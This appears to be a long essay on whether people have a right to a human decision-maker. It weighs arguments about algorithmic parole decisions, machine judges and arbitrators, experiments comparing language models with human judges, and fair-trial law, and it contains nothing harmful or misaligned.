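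They argue from democratic equality that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment, so that the roles could be reversed. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison, so it should not send anyone to prison, however good its record. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. A human juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", which makes the verdict an act of self-rule among equals.

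A parole board member lives under the same criminal law as Owen and could in principle end up in his place. Much of government lacks this reciprocity. An immigration officer who orders a deportation, for example, is usually a citizen and so cannot be deported. Deportation is among the most serious things a state does to anyone, yet a human officer offers hardly more reciprocity there than software would.

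Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For example, people who could face the same treatment have a reason to judge fairly. If reciprocity matters only because it gives judges this incentive, it is unnecessary for software that tests show to be fair. Defenders of reciprocity therefore have to argue that it matters in itself, because an equal's judgment differs in kind from a ruling by something outside the community. Some readers will find this obvious, but others will think it a lot to ask of a prisoner if the equal is more likely to get his case wrong.

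### Answerability

Anyone who keeps a man in prison owes him an explanation and deserves blame if the reasons were bad. Software can produce an explanation, but it cannot lose its job or be ashamed. If it decides alone, the prisoner has nobody to hold responsible for the decision. Tasioulas includes this problem among the questions that would remain even if machines produced better outcomes.

The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* adds a "versioning problem". An obligation needs someone who lasts long enough to owe it, and while a human judge remains the same person from the ruling to the appeal, a developer may retrain or replace a model in between. An agency can, however, store the exact version that refused Owen and run it again ten years later, which nobody can do with a retired board member. That makes the problem smaller than it sounds, but the stored copy still has nothing to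 lose.

Owen could blame the people who chose the system. The prisons minister can answer for using software with a known error rate, much as a transport minister answers for the design of a road. But the minister has never heard of Owen, and if Owen asks why he in particular must stay in prison, the minister can defend only the policy. The strength of the argument also depends on how answerable the humans are, since a board that sends form letters and never revisits its mistakes offers Owen little.

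### Mercy and its price

Suppose the prediction about Owen is sound, but his daughter is dying and the release criteria do not mention dying relatives. He might ask for an exception, arguing that the criteria were not written for cases like his. Or he might ask for mercy, which means accepting that the refusal is justified and hoping for release anyway.

UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a lecture in which Brennan-Marquez says mercy will be far harder to automate than justice. Justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) go further, claiming that automating mercy is impossible even in principle. They connect mercy to reciprocity, since people who are themselves vulnerable to judgment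 are more willing to show it.

Huq replies that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because officials grant it at their discretion and nobody is entitled to it. Mercy has also become scarce in American criminal justice, and he sees no reason to revive it first in the cases that algorithms decide. His reply works against a right to mercy, but it leaves open a right to be considered for it. Even if Owen has no right to go home, he may still have a right to ask someone who could let him, just as citizens may petition a government that is free to refuse.

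Sparks and Jayaram see that kind of discretion as the problem in *Rule by Automation* (2022). They draw on the neo-republican view that people are unfree whenever they depend on someone else's arbitrary will, even a kind one. The classic example is a slave whose master never happens to interfere. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for freedom, a test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. That is hard for a prisoner like Owen when an official might release him out of pity. Software has no will or moods, so he does not need to flatter it.

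An obvious objection is that software carries out the will of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that a general choice made in advance still leaves people less exposed than a fresh choice in every case. They add that the people's representatives should control the adoption of the system, that citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and that it should consider only factors everyone can accept as relevant. A bank's lending algorithm would fail these conditions, and so would Owen's software if he could not challenge the refusal. They also discuss an objection from Dorothea Gädeke, who argues that laws and social arrangements can dominate a group without any individual's will behind them. If a biased system keeps a group of prisoners inside for years, they are not obviously freer because nobody intended it.

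A state could try to have both by letting software grant release on its own and letting an official show mercy only after the software refuses. The official could then help Owen but not make his position worse. He would still have a reason to please her, and some of the people she released would commit crimes that the software had predicted.

### Why Huq rejects the right

Huq tests four possible justifications for a right to a human decision. He considers only decisions in which the state gives an individual a benefit or uses coercion, because the case for a human decision-maker seems strongest there.

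Huq argues that American courts treat accuracy as a property of a whole procedure. Even in a criminal trial, the Constitution requires a low risk of error rather than a guarantee that each verdict is true. When people and software can both do a task, software often makes fewer mistakes. Huq cites a study of domestic violence defendants which estimated that letting software instead of judges decide whom to release could halve reoffending among those released, from 20 percent to 10. He acknowledges that some critics doubt anyone can predict individual violence, but that doubt applies to human predictions too.

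Huq then considers the interests of the person affected, starting with an interest in participating for its own sake. Defendants in American criminal trials may represent themselves even if this harms their case, which looks like a right to participate. But trial rules tightly limit what they can do, and most defendants participate through a lawyer. A human decision-maker also doesn't always make the experience more dignified. An impersonal system could spare a welfare claimant from having to explain embarrassing facts to a powerful stranger who ranks her in minutes and might dislike her.

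A stronger reason for letting people take part is that they have information the system lacks. Catherine Taylor knew that she was not the woman from Illinois, and she could explain this to a human. Huq responds that a right to human review would also attract people with bad claims, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", and that reviewers cannot easily tell them from people with good claims. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim.

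Human review could increase the number of errors, as an invented example shows. Software refuses 1,000 people a benefit, 50 of them by mistake. A hundred people appeal, of whom 20 were entitled to the benefit and 80 were not. The reviewer grants the benefit to 16 of the 20, but also to 20 of the 80. She has decided 76 of the 100 appeals correctly, yet the number of errors has risen from 50 to 54, because 34 people are still wrongly refused and 20 now receive the benefit by mistake.

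The conclusion depends on counting both kinds of error equally. If wrongly refusing someone does twice as much harm as wrongly paying someone, the appeals were worth having, because they cut the total harm from 100 units to 88. For a benefit that pays the rent, a wrongful refusal is usually much worse than an undeserved payment. Huq is right, though, that undeserved payments also have a cost, since the money could have gone to someone in need.

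Huq has two further objections to individual review. The law often fixes in advance which facts count, and then a new fact cannot help, even if the reviewer is sympathetic. And if the system keeps overlooking a fact that does count, Huq, like Citron, would rather the agency fix the system for everyone. He also cites evidence that human overrides often make risk tools less accurate.

The third possible justification concerns how the state reasons. Huq points out that officials often give no reasons, for instance when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Software does have reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose its goal and data. This is a weak answer to Owen, because designers can explain why past violence counts but not why they thought he had been violent.

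Huq gives more weight to the complaint that statistics ignore the individual, and explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both are probably right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been red.

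Suppose an agency accuses a woman of fraud because 90 percent of people with her pattern of claims have cheated. It would have accused her whether or not she had cheated, and an accusation that honesty cannot prevent does little to deter fraud. Huq accepts this problem for findings about past conduct but thinks it matters less for predictions, which make up most of the state's uses of machine learning. He also regards deterrence as the state's interest rather than the individual's. But the woman has her own interest in being able to stay out of trouble by behaving well. Protecting that interest requires evidence about what she did, which software can weigh too.

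Finally, Huq looks at harms to society. Making decisions easier lets a state use its powers more often, which is alarming if the power is a drone strike. Machine learning may also strengthen governments and large companies against everyone else, and removing human discretion can leave less room for the law to develop. Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, adds that people learn moral and political judgment by practising it, so a society that automates such decisions may become worse at making them. Huq sympathises with several of these fears but thinks that individuals exercising a right separately will not resolve them, since half a century of procedural rights for criminal suspects did not stop American states from finding other ways to exert power. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly.

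Huq would exclude machines where the data are inadequate, where nobody can measure what the machines are supposed to predict, and where a decision involves moral judgment. In other cases he proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision". By this he means, at a minimum, a decision by a system that meets the industry's standards and does not rely on flawed training data. The system should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. In Taylor's case, he would ask whether the system that classified her was flawed, rather than whether it made a mistake about her.

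### One thousand people at 20 percent

Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly than Huq does. A score is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. If Owen's software is calibrated and scores 1,000 prisoners at 20 percent, about 200 of them should reoffend within two years of release. Chance could easily make the number anything from 175 to 225.

The prison service refuses release to everyone with a score of 20 percent, so about 800 people who would have kept out of trouble stay in prison, even though the software has not malfunctioned. Whether 800 is too many depends on how much risk the public should accept, which can't be determined by checking the software's calibration.

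The group may also hide large differences in risk. If 500 of the prisoners have a 5 percent risk and the other 500 have a 35 percent risk, then 25 of the first half and 175 of the second will reoffend, for a total of 200. The score is therefore perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong about every prisoner. Better data could separate the two halves, but checking calibration alone would not show that it was needed.

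A calibrated score can also burden one community more than another. Suppose the 1,000 refusals come from 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from the city and 1,000 from the countryside. The software scores 800 city prisoners and 200 rural ones at 20 percent, and everyone else at 5 percent. Both scores are accurate for both groups. Yet among prisoners who would not have reoffended, the service refuses 77 percent of those from the city and 17 percent of those from the countryside. Huq explains that common measures of error cannot all be equal across groups in cases like this. He treats the disparity as a question of equality rather than accuracy, and notes that human decisions can produce the same pattern with more mistakes overall.

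Suppose that Owen's file lists an assault committed by another man with the same name, and that without it his score would be 5 percent. Correcting the error would lower the expected number of reoffenders in the group from 200 to 199.85, a change too small for an audit of the totals to detect. Owen could therefore spend two more years in prison even though the system passes every test of calibration.

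Huq's wider standard would help Owen if confused records were common enough to count as flawed data, but much less if his is a rare mistake in a good system. Huq notes that criminal trials also tolerate some wrongful convictions, because they require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. But an innocent prisoner with new evidence can still appeal, even if the overall error rate is acceptable. Owen needs to see the file, dispute the assault and get a new decision, though that decision does not obviously have to come from a human.

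### A right to a better decision

Coglianese, who argued that American agencies could automate much of their work under existing law, develops Huq's proposal in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He argues that people also follow procedures to reach judgments, so the question is whether these human "algorithms" work better than digital ones. If a machine does better in the ways that matter, that counts against any right to a worse decision by a human. Careful testing is again one of his conditions.

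An advantage of this principle, which defenders of human decisions tend to overlook, is that a disabled claimant who has waited two years for a hearing could also use it to demand a decision by software. Coglianese expects that people may eventually claim a right to machine decisions in some cases.

The difficulty is deciding what "better" means. If it means fewer errors, Tasioulas would answer that processes matter as well as outcomes. Most people would want an elected parliament even if a benevolent dictator might choose wiser policies. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez similarly present role-reversibility as a reason to keep certain decisions human even if machines become superior in every practical respect. If "better" includes who decides and whether that person can answer for the decision, a right to a better decision may sometimes be a right to a human one. Both sides could accept Coglianese's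 phrase, which is part of its appeal.

Defenders of the right have not agreed where it applies, and Tasioulas admits that "the devil is in the detail". His clearest examples are prison sentences and killing on the battlefield, and he doubts that anyone needs to be a liberal or a democrat to find machine authority over them appalling. These examples don't settle whether the right applies to decisions about housing benefit.

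### What people say they want

Coglianese suspects that much of the public would choose automation over a slow or perfunctory official. He mentions Carvana, which advertises how easily people can sell it a car through its app, and eBay, where customers who use the automated dispute service are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But advertising is poor evidence of what people want, and a dispute over an online purchase has far lower stakes than a prison sentence.

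Surveys about more serious decisions point the other way. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults on AI in hiring. Seventy-one percent opposed letting it make the final decision, and 7 percent were in favour. Yet 47 percent thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and only 15 percent thought it would be worse. Evidently, few of the people who expected AI to be more consistent wanted it to make the final decision.

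Experiments suggest some reasons why people prefer human decisions. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered university students a free stress assessment. About 40 percent signed up when they expected a doctor and about 27 percent when they expected a computer, although both groups read that the provider was equally accurate. Further experiments traced the reluctance to people's fear that the machine would overlook what was unusual about them, which is close to the argument from dignity. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, found that people disliked machines making moral choices in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the results were good. They objected mainly because they believed that machines cannot fully think or feel, and they objected less when the machine only gave advice.

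Huq quotes a 2018 study in which some participants thought it unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data at all. A better explanation is unlikely to persuade people who object to the whole idea. He also mentions a survey from the same year by the consulting firm Accenture, in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. The survey is weaker evidence of how people feel about machines, because virtual care often means a human doctor on a screen.

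For other tasks, people like machines. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people making numerical estimates relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from other people. Huq cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might feel the same. Most of this research predates the everyday use of language models, so attitudes may have changed since.

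Following a preference for human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

*A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, acknowledges that not every personal preference deserves recognition as a right. Huq goes further and suspects that the demand for human review may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation will not share. He may be right about the next generation, but its indifference would not prove the objection mistaken, because people can get used to a loss. The experiments are more useful for identifying which features people care about, since a machine might now be able to supply some of them.

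### When the machine can listen and explain

Huq wrote in 2020 about tools that turned a fixed set of facts into a prediction. Suppose the prison service replaces its software with an equally accurate system built on a language model. The new system interviews Owen, reads his letters, checks his claim about the other man's assault and changes its decision if he is right. It also gives him its real reasons. Today's models can do much of this, though their stated reasons may not be the real ones.

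If the machine decides better, accuracy is no longer a reason to have a human decide. The remaining worry is that a flaw in the system would affect every prison at once, while board members tend to make different mistakes. A second, independently built system could catch some of those flaws, so this worry justifies a check on the first system, but not necessarily a human one.

The argument from participation changes more. Owen can now supply facts and see them alter the result, which is most of what he wanted from a hearing. But Huq's case against individual appeals also weakens. He worried about spending scarce resources on them, and rehearing a case by machine could cost very little. He also assumed that software would use a closed list of facts, and this system can consider one that nobody anticipated. Elizabeth Taylors would still appeal, so the system would have to be good at checking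 their stories. If it is, the right to contest a decision becomes easier to defend, but requiring a human reviewer becomes harder to justify.

The complaint about profiles mostly disappears, because the system has considered what is particular to Owen. So does the complaint about missing reasons, if the reasons are genuine. The argument from dignity then rests on the thought that nobody paid attention to him. Software can process everything he says, but it is at best uncertain whether that counts as anyone listening.

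Huq's limit on machine decisions also needs rethinking. He excluded morally charged decisions because he saw no prospect of machines handling them in the foreseeable future. Language models can now produce long discussions of such questions and answer objections to their conclusions. They may still judge badly, as people do, but a limit based on technical inability weakens as the technology improves. Anyone who wants to reserve these decisions for people now needs a moral reason, such as reciprocity or answerability, and Huq rejected the moral reasons he examined.

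The argument from mercy survives only in part. The new system could make an exception for a dying daughter even if the criteria did not mention one, and an agency could authorise it to be lenient without any such ground. If mercy means only undeserved leniency, a machine can provide it. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need a richer idea, that mercy must come from someone who could have needed it too. Mercy is also hard to provide at scale. A system that handles every case consistently would have to release everyone in Owen's position, so its leniency would soon become a rule, and prisoners' lawyers would learn which pleas worked. A board member can be merciful once without promising the next prisoner anything, though that prisoner may reasonably call this unfair.

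A system that can listen and explain still cannot go to prison, so these abilities do not provide reciprocity. The argument from reciprocity is therefore as strong, and as narrow, as it was against simpler software.

Answerability still matters too, but it may require less than a human decision. An official could study the system's reasons, adopt the decision as her own and explain it to Owen in person. This would work only if she could refuse to adopt it. Refusing will get harder as the system improves, because she will be blamed more for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly agreeing with it. If she ends up approving whatever the system decides, Owen again has nobody to hold responsible.

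Society's worries grow stronger if a system can both hear and score cases. Such a system could replace far more officials, which makes Bhorat's concern about lost judgment more pressing, and it would give whoever controls its instructions influence over every case at once. Huq would still answer that these are reasons to design institutions carefully, and that giving Owen a right is an indirect way to do it.

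The remaining arguments for a human decision have to justify harm to other people. Suppose the board would wrongly keep 100 of every 1,000 applicants in prison, and the system only 50. Reserving the decision for humans would then wrongly keep 50 more people in prison, some of whom would gladly have chosen the system. The state could let each prisoner choose. Owen might prefer the board because it could take pity on him, while someone who feared its prejudices could choose the system. But dangerous prisoners would also choose the board if they thought they could charm it, and their future victims would have no say in the choice.

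## Must judges, lawmakers and ministers be human?

Someone who loses a benefit or a parole hearing because of faulty software can often take the case to a judge. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, calls a final judicial decision "your last chance to assert your rights" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026). He also thinks it inevitable that machines will decide many routine cases. If they do, that last chance may not involve a person. Parliaments and cabinets raise a further problem because they make the rules that officials and judges apply.

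### The case for machine judges

Courts are slow in much of the world, and a right to a human judge is of little use to someone who will wait ten years to see one. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, figures he takes from Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology.

Susskind thinks people should judge a court by its results. He considers it a fallacy to assume that a machine must think like a judge to do a judge's work. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed a test based on results in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). A panel of expert lawyers reads judgments by human judges and by a machine. If the machine's judgments persuade the panel at least as well as the human ones, Volokh would in principle let it decide cases, however it reaches its conclusions.

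Cass Sunstein, another American law professor, adds an argument from consistency. He distinguishes bias, which pushes decisions in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between them. Noise can arise because a judge is harsher after a football defeat, because some judges are harsher than others, or because judges differ in which kinds of people they treat harshly. Sunstein and two co-authors cite American asylum cases, which courts assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. A program with fixed code gives the same answer to the same application every time.

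Sunstein accepts that a program can be perfectly consistent and still wrong every time. Language models may not even be consistent. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a test in which some older models changed their answer to the same legal dispute in up to half of the cases, even at the setting meant to make them most predictable.

### Complying with the law or merely conforming to it

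John Tasioulas, who defends a right to a human decision more generally, answers these arguments using a standard that seems to favour machines. He sets aside mercy and democracy and considers only the rule of law, in what philosophers call a "thin" sense. He takes its eight requirements from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller: laws must be general, public, forward-looking, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must actually apply them. Thicker theories add human rights or democracy, which would make the standard harder for a machine to meet.

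Machines look most promising on the last item on Fuller's list, which he called congruence, because they do not take bribes or get tired. But Tasioulas distinguishes complying with a rule, which means following it because it is the rule, from merely conforming to it. A driver whose old van can't go faster than 30 miles an hour conforms to a 30 limit without complying with it. Volokh is content with a judge that only conforms, as long as it does so often enough.

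Tasioulas thinks this misses the purpose of the rule of law, which is to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and decide for themselves. People read the law, or pay someone to read it, and plan accordingly. A court respects that planning when it decides for the same legal reasons that people could have used to plan. He compares this to choosing a spouse, which most people have reason to do themselves even if a parent would choose better.

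A court that respects people in this way must explain its decisions, and Tasioulas sets four conditions for the explanation. It must exist, the people affected must be able to understand it, and it must justify the decision in law. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, which explains its answers but doesn't justify them. Fourth, the legal reasons must have helped to produce the decision. Tasioulas calls a justification that played no part in the decision a sort of fool's gold, whereas Volokh asks only that an AI judge give reasons that support its result.

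Tasioulas thinks that replacing human judges with machines would sacrifice a kind of reciprocity as well as answerability. He means that judge and citizen guide themselves by the same law and recognise each other as able to do so, whereas Brennan-Marquez and Henderson mean that the roles could be reversed. In a trial, each side argues its case, and the judge shows in the ruling that someone has considered the arguments. Tasioulas finds the same idea in Plato's *Laws*, which contrasts two kinds of doctor. One explains the illness to free patients and persuades them to accept treatment. The other, whose method Tasioulas likens to machine learning, treats slaves by trial and error and explains nothing.

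A defender of machines can reply that this compares real software with ideal judges. Many judges are hard to understand, and some write their reasons after making up their minds. Tasioulas answers that human judges could at least do better, and that this hope has value. But it offers little comfort to a litigant who has lost before a careless judge. He also concedes that his argument does not rule machines out. Better and faster decisions might outweigh what people lose, depending on the kind of case, and machines might replace judges in some areas and assist them in others.

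His chapter grew out of a 2021 lecture, when he could say that no existing system had passed anything like Volokh's test. He was thinking of programs that find statistical patterns in past cases. A language model can apply a stated rule to the facts, though it may still be unclear whether the rule produced the answer. One way to test this is to change the rule, keep the rest of the case the same and see whether the decision changes.

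### When judges and machines decide the same case

Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann published an experiment of this kind in 2024, with 61 American federal judges. In their invented case, Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries when a friend, Gary Rodgers, crashes the car they are in. A court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska law has no cap. The crash happens in one of these states, and both friends live in the other.

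The judges had to choose which state's law applied. Some were told to imagine sitting in Wyoming, and the rest in South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This produced eight versions of the case.

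Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-5, 25 times for each version. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the human judges did so 52 percent of the time. Their figures for each version show where the judges departed from the legally correct choice.

| Court and place of the crash | Correct law | Judges who followed it, sympathetic Parker | Judges who followed it, sympathetic Rodgers |
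|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, crash in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming, crash in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota, crash in Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota, crash in Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 18% | 33% |

Only a handful of judges saw each version, so the result for any one version could easily be due to chance. Sympathy had no significant effect overall. The pattern was clearer for the cap. With the eight versions weighted equally, 46 percent of judges followed the law when doing so would have cost Parker $500,000, compared with 76 percent when it would not. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought the cap unjust and found a way around it.

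They also doubt that all of these departures were mistakes. South Dakota's standard requires judges to weigh several connections with each state, and one judge called the friends' shared home "trivial" beside everything that had happened in Kansas. The Wyoming rule leaves much less room for discretion. Judges followed it about 77 percent of the time across its four versions, so a fairer summary is that they departed from a clear rule in roughly a quarter of cases. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, which may explain some of these departures.

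The experiment also bears on the difference between complying and conforming. GPT-5's answer changed whenever the law required it and never changed with sympathy alone. A system that relied on an irrelevant clue, like the snow behind the huskies, would have failed, as the older GPT-4.1 did. It always chose the state where the friends lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. Its overall score of 50 percent was close to the judges' 52, but it came from a consistent error, which Sunstein warned about.

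Newer models generally did better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, its predecessor scored 92 percent, and most of the others scored higher than the judges. Tasioulas could still say that tracking a rule is different from being committed to it. That difference probably matters less to Parker, who mainly wants the law to decide her case.

Human judges don't always pass Tasioulas's test either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment by Spamann and Lars Klöhn. In the original, 31 federal judges heard an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The experiment varied whether the commander deeply regretted the violence or mocked the tribunal, and whether an earlier ruling supported upholding or reversing the conviction. When the ruling supported upholding it, all the judges upheld the unremorseful commander's conviction, but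 only 40 percent upheld the remorseful commander's. GPT-4o upheld the remorseful commander's conviction in all 25 runs, as did 91 percent of law students.

The earlier ruling was persuasive rather than binding, and remorse might conceivably be evidence of a commander's intentions. But none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. If sympathy influenced them, as the results suggest, their explanations left out part of the cause of their decisions, which is the fault Tasioulas finds in machines.

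Posner and Saran hesitate to conclude that the machine was the better judge. It behaved like the students, who are not qualified to be judges, and experienced judges may depart from the formal law to avoid injustice. A later ruling gives this view some support. In 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's real damages cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. In a sense, judges who disliked the cap had anticipated this change. Still, the Kansas court changed the law openly, in a ruling that others could read and criticise. If a judge quietly picks Nebraska law to help Parker, Rodgers has to pay roughly half of the full award himself, without the chance to read and criticise the judge's reason.

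### How fair an AI judge seems

People mostly prefer human judges. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists a study in which Americans trusted judges more when they relied on their own expertise than when they used AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng, which found that people in the United States were generally averse to AI judges, but that members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did. This may be because people who expect prejudice from a human judge have less to lose with an AI judge.

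The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even though they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps to explain the preference. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports that participants in the experiment rated a human judge's decision as procedurally fairer than a robot judge's in a consumer dispute, a bail decision and a sentencing. The gap narrowed when the robot judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. It seemed to come mainly from doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness. If so, some of it may disappear as people see machines decide well. The preference is also not universal. In another experiment, 958 Dutch participants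 rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' decisions in some important legal matters.

A court needs losing parties to accept its rulings, so these attitudes matter even if they are based on a mistake. They are a reason to introduce machine judges slowly, but weaker evidence that anyone has a right to a human judge.

### Does a fair trial already require a human?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, uses very similar words and adds that the tribunal must be competent. Neither article mentions humans, but Farooqui argues that both imply a human judge, because nobody drafting the European text in 1950 had any reason to state this explicitly.

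Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, also wrote in a 2025 report that the right to such a tribunal "requires access to a human judge". The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe called in 2021 for a guaranteed human judge at every stage of a case. But a rapporteur's report does not bind states, lawyers have an interest in keeping courts as they are, and the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on a machine judge.

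Impartiality is the weakest basis for the claim. Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, thinks people may one day be able to show that AI decisions are fair and impartial, and so doubts that Article 6 covers the problem.

Judicial independence offers a stronger argument for human judges. The legal scholar Marcin Górski argues that a program always depends on the people who build and train it. Governments also appoint and pay human judges, but a minister who dislikes their rulings can't change how all of them think overnight. Someone who controls a model's updates could quickly change how it decides cases in every court that uses it. A state could reduce this danger by giving an independent judicial body control of the model, but that body would then have more power over rulings than any chief justice has had.

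The phrase "established by law" may also support the case that judges must be human. In a 2020 case about Iceland's court of appeal, the European Court held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, including moral integrity. That description doesn't fit a machine well. The court reads the convention in the light of present conditions, so it could reinterpret the requirement, but it would have to depart from the wording of its own judgment. Article 6 also obliges a court to examine the parties' arguments properly. Farooqui thinks a machine would struggle to do this, but that is less convincing now that language models can answer a long legal brief point by point.

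The European Court would therefore probably reject a fully automated criminal court if a case reached it soon, but the text of the convention leaves the judges a choice. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) recalls suggesting that lawyers consider whether and how to amend the convention for the machine age. This would hardly be necessary if Article 6 clearly settled the matter.

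Even a firm requirement for human judges would leave some work to machines. Under the European Court's case law, an administrative body that falls short of Article 6 may decide first, as long as a proper court can then review both the facts and the law. A machine could therefore rule on a housing benefit if a human judge could fully reconsider the result. Ordinary courts, however, must meet the standard themselves even when an appeal is available (*De Cubber v. Belgium*, 1984). *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats an appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard, but under *De Cubber* an appeal might not be enough to justify using a machine as a trial court. Article 6 also does not obviously forbid a human judge from adopting a machine's draft.

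Vos has suggested a different right, to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence. He places pensions and the calculation of injury damages at the mechanical end of a spectrum, and taking a child from its parents, switching off life support and some sentencing decisions at the other. He admits that the line is hard to draw, and Parker's case shows why. It concerned only how much money she should get, yet many judges apparently could not bring themselves to apply the law on that point.

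### What courts and arbitrators do now

The best-known example of a machine judge, Estonia's, does not exist. In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing an AI system to decide claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) and other academic works repeated the story. Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied it in February 2022, saying that the public sector had no such project and no ambition to start one. The ministry was looking at automating procedural steps, such as those for undisputed payment claims.

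Some judges use AI as an assistant. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT about the law in a case about whether an insurer could charge fees for an autistic boy's therapy. He put its answers in his ruling, which favoured the boy. In August 2024, in judgment T-323, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision and given legal reasons for it before consulting the chatbot. But the court also held that AI may not replace a judge in weighing evidence, reasoning or deciding, and that judges who use it must say so and check its output. It ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines.

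The ruling protects what Tasioulas cares about, since it requires the judge to reach the decision by her own reasoning. But it is hard to enforce, because if a judge asks the chatbot first and then presents its idea as her own, the judgment will not show it.

American judges have no comparable national ruling. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* cites surveys suggesting that most federal judges use AI tools in some way. One appeals judge openly asked a model whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy includes installing a trampoline in the ground. Others are warier. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit criticised a trial judge's use of AI in a footnote to an opinion. Judge Edith Jones wrote that AI must not substitute for legal judgment, according to LegalTech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judge's AI Use* (2026).

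Arbitration has gone further, because the parties can choose who decides their dispute. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* profiles Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who heads the American Arbitration Association. In November 2025, the association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award. Although both sides must agree to use the system, a human arbitrator still reviews the draft before issuing the award.

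### Can people agree to a machine?

Vos expects machine rulings in court to start in the same way, with only parties who agree using them at first. He thinks acceptance will then "rapidly become automatic" because machines are so much faster and cheaper. He mentions a recommendation from Le Club des Juristes, a French group, to consider algorithms for personal injury compensation. He also insists that people should give up a human judge only with fully informed consent and after legislation.

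These two expectations are hard to reconcile, because people who accept something automatically are unlikely to be well informed about it. Vos himself warned in 2024 that requiring consent would serve no practical purpose, since companies would collect it as routinely as they do for cookies. His later condition that legislators must act first is more useful because it does not depend on how carefully each litigant reads a form.

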